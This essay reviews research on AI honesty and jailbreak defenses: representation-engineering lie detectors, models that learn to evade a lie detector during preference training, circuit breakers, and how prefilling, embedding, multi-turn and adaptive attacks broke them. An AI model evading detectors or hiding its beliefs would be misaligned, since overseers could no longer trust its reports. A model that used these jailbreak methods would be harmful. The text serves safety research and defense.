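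RepE does best on the last requirement, because steering changes the output. Subtracting the honesty vector made a model say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. But as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a deceiver needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. The vector could be switching the model between playing an honest and a dishonest character, which would produce the same result without showing where the beliefs are.

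Herrmann and Levinstein reject the popular objection that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still track the truth because it helps them reproduce. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal representations, but adds that not every representation is a belief. Beliefs have their own standard of correctness, so it is a mistake to believe it is raining on a sunny day but not to imagine it. Finding a direction that picks out true sentences doesn't by itself show that it belongs to a belief rather than another kind of representation.

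Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the most direct test of Zou's honesty vector in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They rebuilt the vector in Llama 3.3 70B and had the model answer factual questions in character, for instance as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The scores below give the probability that the vector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

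| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Each answer read with the instructions that produced it | 0.921 |
| Both answers read with the character's instructions | 0.824 |
| Context makes the wrong answer more probable | 0.588 |
| The wrong answer obeys a formatting rule that the right one breaks | 0.069 |

In the last test, the model was given instructions such as to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, and the vector nearly always favored the wrong one. This is probably because Zou and his co-authors built the vector using only true statements, so a model told to play a dishonest person was disobeying whenever it stated one. Honesty and obedience always went together in the examples, and the method could not separate them.

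The same study contains the best evidence in Zou's favor. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the model was told to give a wrong answer, and it scored at least 0.976 on every test. They designed the training to remove these particular confusions, but the probe also worked on characters absent from that training. Llama therefore probably carries a signal of truth that persists while it plays a role, and Zou's method failed to isolate it. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more such confusions remain.

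Testing detectors is harder still on models that hide a belief without being told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe, and used their written reasoning to check for the hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie, and Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about beliefs. The check matters because, as a post of the same title explains, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Most of the trained models that the post surveys showed little sign of holding the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so a detector that doesn't flag them as lying may be right.

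### Prompting against steering

After the talk, a listener asked how RepE compares with prompting and fine-tuning for making models honest. Zou answered that prompting has a relatively small effect and fine-tuning needs a lot of labeled data, whereas RepE needs no labels and generalizes well from perhaps 128 examples.

His paper supports part of this. On TruthfulQA, telling models to be truthful didn't raise their standard scores, while adding the reading vector took the 13B model from 35.9% to 42.4%. The best method, which reached 54.0%, runs each question with a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adds the difference between the two sets of activations. The strongest result therefore comes from amplifying a prompt, and it takes more than three times as much computation. Fitting v needs no labels, but the researchers used a few labeled examples to choose the layer and to determine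 which end of v corresponded to truthfulness.

On a wider range of concepts, prompting easily outperforms the other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two small Gemma-2 models to work each of 500 concepts into their answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance.

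| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Zou's reading vector | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Subtracting one average activation from another uses the same activations as Zou's method and detects concepts far better, so the weakness seems to be how he fits the direction rather than the idea of reading activations. The comparison was somewhat unfair to him, since Wu and colleagues paired their examples at random, and his paper reports better results from pairs that differ only in the concept. They also left out his strongest steering method. Their benchmark refutes the general claim that prompting does little, but it didn't test honesty, which is harder to get from a model by prompting than a mention of a bridge.

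Rankings like these can also change with more careful work. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, did poorly in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought their performance close to that of a standard form of fine-tuning by choosing and labeling the features better.

Zou's claim about generalization has fared worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, so an average improvement can hide many answers that got worse. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews this work, the effects also shrank under unfamiliar instructions, and vectors generalized best when the model already tended to behave as desired. Both papers concern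 a method closely related to Zou's. More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained whole models to spot lies, but on unfamiliar cases these barely beat models that had only a prompt.

### Training against a lie detector

Another listener asked whether Zou's measure of truth was robust enough to train against. He replied that a measure stops being good once it becomes the target, and that researchers should keep their benchmarks separate from their methods. He didn't say whether a lie detector would still work after a model was trained against it.

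Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector depends on how the model is trained. They used a detector to help label 65,000 pairs of answers, in which the deceptive answer contradicted information in the prompt. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. A model that learned by generating its own answers and receiving scores for them could end up deceptive more than 85% of the time, while one that learned from fixed pairs of answers stayed under 25% with realistic detectors.

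Deception also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a post on the same experiments, reports that with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising this penalty cut deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At that detection rate, a lie chosen at random would score 0.32 × 2 − 0.68 = −0.04 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth, so the models gained from lying only because they had learned which lies the detector missed.

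These models had to fool a detector that read the original model's activations, so they only needed to find the right wording, without disguising their own internal states. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can also train a model to evade a detector that reads its own activations, and recommends combining such detectors with other checks. FAR.AI's deception team still argues, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), that reading internal representations is more promising than monitoring outputs alone.

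## Circuit breakers and the test of a robust defense

Zou also built a defense against jailbreaks called a circuit breaker. It changes a model's activations so that the model's output becomes incoherent when the model starts to write something harmful. A lie detector, by contrast, only reads the activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its first tests.

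### The argument for disrupting harmful states

Zou argues that jailbreaks work because refusal is one early decision, and once past it, a model can move easily from one harmful state to another. In his view, training against known attacks also leaves models vulnerable to new ones. He concludes that a defense should disrupt the harmful states themselves, because every successful attack must reach them.

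The paper has good evidence that whether a model refuses is mostly determined at the start of its answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The small model Llama-3-8B complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly and with 84.9% when the attacker supplied the opening. The paper also has evidence that training against one attack doesn't carry over to others. A version of the open model Mistral-7B trained against GCG complied with 7.8% of requests carrying a GCG suffix, but with 59.9% when another model kept rewording the request.

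The conclusion also assumes that harmful answers pass through recognizable states however the attacker obtained them. Zou and his co-authors treat these states as "independent of any attack capable of eliciting" them. That may not hold for an attack that extracts the information in disguised form. Even if it does, developers still have to anticipate the kinds of harm, if not the kinds of attack. The researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its protection against other categories depended on how closely they were related to the one it was trained on.

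### How representation rerouting works

The main technique in the paper is representation rerouting. The researchers take a model already trained to refuse harmful requests and keep a frozen copy for reference. They then train the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama, examples of proper refusals. A harmful request usually makes Llama refuse before it reaches a harmful state, so the researchers also include harmful answers without the requests that led to them.

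Write h for the frozen copy's activations on a text and h′ for those of the model in training. Training minimizes

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖h − h′‖

where the first term uses the harmful answers and the second uses the retain set.

The first term is the rerouting loss. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the frozen copy's activations on a harmful answer are (1, 2). The model in training starts with the same activations, so the cosine is 1. If training moves them to (2, −1), the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the cosine and the loss are both zero. Moving them to the opposite direction, (−1, −2), would not reduce the loss further, because negative cosines count as zero. The later layers now receive activations unrelated to those that lead to a harmful answer, and the model produces nonsense or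 refuses. Zou described this to his audience as "a sort of allergic reaction".

The second term, the retain loss, is the distance between the two models' activations on text where the model's behavior should not change. Without it, the model could minimize the rerouting loss by scrambling its activations on all text. The weight a starts high and b starts at zero, and the two are equal by the end of training.

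Refusal training and adversarial training correct the words a model writes, while rerouting corrects the activations that produce them and uses no attacks as training examples. A probe reads those activations without changing them, and other software stops the answer if the probe detects harm. An output filter is usually a separate model that reads the answer. Rerouting is harder to remove than a probe or filter because it is part of the weights, though Zou conceded that a white-box attacker could probably defeat Cygnet, for instance by fine-tuning it.

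### What the first tests found

Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on Mistral and Llama with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They sent the requests without any attack and then with nine kinds of attack. The figures below show the percentage of requests each model complied with, except in the last row, which scores how well each model followed ordinary instructions, out of 10.

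| Test | Mistral | Mistral trained against GCG | Mistral, rerouted | Llama | Llama, rerouted | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Request reworded by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilled opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
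| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary instructions | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

Here, Cygnet is a version of Llama that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling activations. The attacks that the paper calls unseen were not in the training data, but the researchers used some stored attacks from HarmBench to choose their settings.

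Rerouting made the model less useful to ordinary users than the last row suggests. On real conversations with chatbots, it raised Llama's refusals from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside test of the released code and models, found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of harmless prompts, many of which mention a dangerous subject without asking for anything dangerous. Some of the gain in robustness may therefore come from the model becoming stricter about borderline requests.

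Rerouting also worked on a model that accepts images. When the researchers altered pictures to make the model comply with harmful requests, the rerouted model complied 84% less often than the original, and its scores on two ordinary benchmarks were within 0.5% of the original's. Rerouting doesn't solve the older problem of adversarial examples, as the researchers acknowledge. An attacker who wants a picture of an orange labeled as a banana doesn't need the model to enter a harmful state, so rerouting has nothing to disrupt.

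The same limit matters for agents. The researchers gave a rerouted Llama 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment, and compliance fell by more than 80% even when they forced the model to begin by calling a tool. But the user made these requests openly. An indirect prompt injection often tries to make the agent do something unremarkable, like forwarding an email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it. A circuit breaker would probably have nothing to detect there, which may be one reason Zou left the method out of his 2025 talk on agents.

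### The dispute with Fabien Roger

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thought the excitement about the paper was premature. He argued that a rerouted model must contain something like a classifier that recognizes harmful text before it scrambles its own activations. If so, developers could get the same protection more simply by training a probe. He gave a 70% chance that good probes trained on the same data would match or beat circuit breakers. He also gave an 80% chance that someone would find effective text jailbreaks within three months for any Cygnet model whose weights Gray Swan released, and a 50% chance for any that it offered only through an interface.

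Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the team had thought of testing a detector but hadn't got around to it. He accepted that a detector might do about as well, and said he cared more about performance than about which method achieved it. He also said that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, that nobody had claimed the problem was solved, and that even a day's resistance would be a large advance by the field's standards.

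The team then set each probe to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did, and tested the probes and the rerouted model on plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. On average, the rerouted Mistral complied with 11.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.3% for the better of two probes. For Llama the figures were 3.1% and 6.8%. The probes did worse even though the attacks did not target them, which should have made them look better than they were.

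Roger spent a day working with the released code and admitted that he had been mostly wrong on the predictions it could test. He still expected probes to perform as well as rerouting if researchers put equal work into both. He also noticed that the rerouted Llama rarely broke off in the middle of a harmful answer and far more often refused at once. It therefore seemed more like a very good classifier of requests than a device that interrupts harmful thoughts. This weakens Zou's explanation of where the protection comes from, though it doesn't reduce the measured protection.

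### Twenty-five models in public

Zou told his audience in October 2024 that benchmark numbers always look good and that the real test was Gray Swan's public contest. The company had put 25 models online under hidden names and invited anyone to attack them through a chat interface. According to Zou and Hausenloy, a model counted as jailbroken once a participant had gotten it to produce everything on a list of behaviors, including instructions for violence, hacking and making drugs. Zou said that all the models from other developers were jailbroken in about an hour, while some Cygnet models still had not been after a month. One Cygnet model had been partly jailbroken. Zou called its output borderline because the attackers had largely supplied the harmful text themselves and asked the model to repeat it.

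The contest ended with 23 of the 25 models broken. The two most resilient were Gray Swan's prototypes cygnet-bulwark and cygnet-knox, though Zou and Hausenloy don't say whether anyone broke them completely. This is better evidence than a benchmark, since the attackers could adapt and were competing for prize money. But Gray Swan was testing its own product, and by Zou and Hausenloy's account the contest measured only resistance. A model that refused everything would have won, so judging the defense also requires knowing how useful the two prototypes were to honest users. The result also doesn't show how much of the resistance came from circuit breakers and how much from Cygnet's other defenses.

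### Attackers who adapt

Outside researchers soon got much worse results for circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved the attack that adjusts a model's embeddings directly and reached 100% success against the released models, compared with the 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama reported in the original paper. This refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to worst-case white-box attacks. The result matters for open-weight models but is little evidence about chatbots that users can reach only through an interface. The original paper had called this kind of access unrealistically strong.

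The next test needed no special access. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers to hold ordinary conversations with four defended models. Up to three people had 30 minutes each to try each of 240 HarmBench requests, and reviewers checked the successes. The red teamers broke Cygnet on 70.4% of the requests, taking an average of 16.5 minutes per successful attack. The original paper had reported a 0% success rate for every text-based attack on Cygnet. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the red teamers had several tries and several turns. About 92% of all successful HarmBench attacks in the study took more than one turn.

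Zou's paper claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so this result doesn't contradict its numbers, but it shows that they can't be used as a guide to safety in practice. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than plain rerouting, yet the red teamers broke it more often. The result also supports Roger's doubts about Cygnet. It is compatible with the contest's outcome, because the models there may have been newer versions and an attacker had to obtain the whole list of behaviors. The program from Cherepanova and colleagues for a December 2024 workshop lists a talk on Li's paper about an hour after Zou's.

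The most damaging test came from two of Zou's co-authors on the GCG paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers on HarmBench, they succeeded 100% of the time, using a language model that learned from feedback to write better attacks. The attacks were in readable text, so unrealistic access to embeddings can't explain the result. It refutes the hope that rerouting would generalize to any attack by targeting the harmful states behind them all.

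Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, a description Zou rejects. He seems to be right, since his training data consisted of harmful answers rather than attacks, but that doesn't change the 100% attack success rate. The paper leaves open how much protection remains against ordinary attackers, because Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large computing budgets and tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also didn't test Cygnet.

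Zou made much the same criticism of evaluations in December 2025. He named HarmBench among the benchmarks that rely on fixed behaviors and attacks that don't adapt, and warned that doing well on them gives "a false sense of security". His own 2024 results came from HarmBench, with attacks not designed to defeat rerouting.

### Safeguards in 2026

The large laboratories now protect a model with several defenses, including probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic in which a probe that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% refused by the previous generation. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a single attack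 that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. An earlier version without probes had also survived the paid contest, but experts outside the contest broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort, so the final system's record may partly depend on who has tried to break it.

Even a successful attack may make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, using two techniques that could get past the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore get poor advice, although the gap between the two scores suggests that better techniques would reduce accuracy less.

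Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone. They cite the circuit breaker paper as an example of one probe design, and they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The harmfulness probe is therefore the idea from Zou's 2024 paper that has visibly reached production, although the paper presented it as second best to rerouting. Probes predate Zou's work. A company can adjust or replace one without retraining the model, which is a practical advantage over rerouting.

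Safeguards still differ widely between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit that hosted Zou's talks, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, and estimates the cost of finding one. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Gemini's poor result shows that using probes somewhere in production doesn't guarantee robustness, though the probes may not have covered the version or the kinds of request that FAR.AI tested.

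These prices are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), treats its standard as a minimum, so a system that fails it is insecure, but one that passes may be too. Still, the results changed the outlook of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that he had long been pessimistic about such defenses but is now relatively optimistic, partly because developers can monitor a model's internal states.

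Gray Swan's founders also see progress. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that laboratories had made their models substantially more robust since the first contest. A few months earlier, he had told Latent Space that his company's automated attacker could still break the frontier models that laboratories sent the company. Both statements are consistent with FAR.AI's results, in which the best models became hard to break but could still be broken.

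Zou's forecasts have varied in tone. In April 2025 he and Hausenloy described "a perpetual race", though they pointed to gains such as a rise in safety scores on a set of known jailbreaks from 37% for GPT-4 to about 72% for newer OpenAI models. By December he was "generally hopeful for resolving these problems". FAR.AI's results support the more cautious April view, that a company can make a closed model much harder to misuse if it invests in several layers of defense. FAR.AI didn't test the December hope, which was about agents. It measured whether users could get dangerous help from a model, not whether a third party's web page could take control of it.
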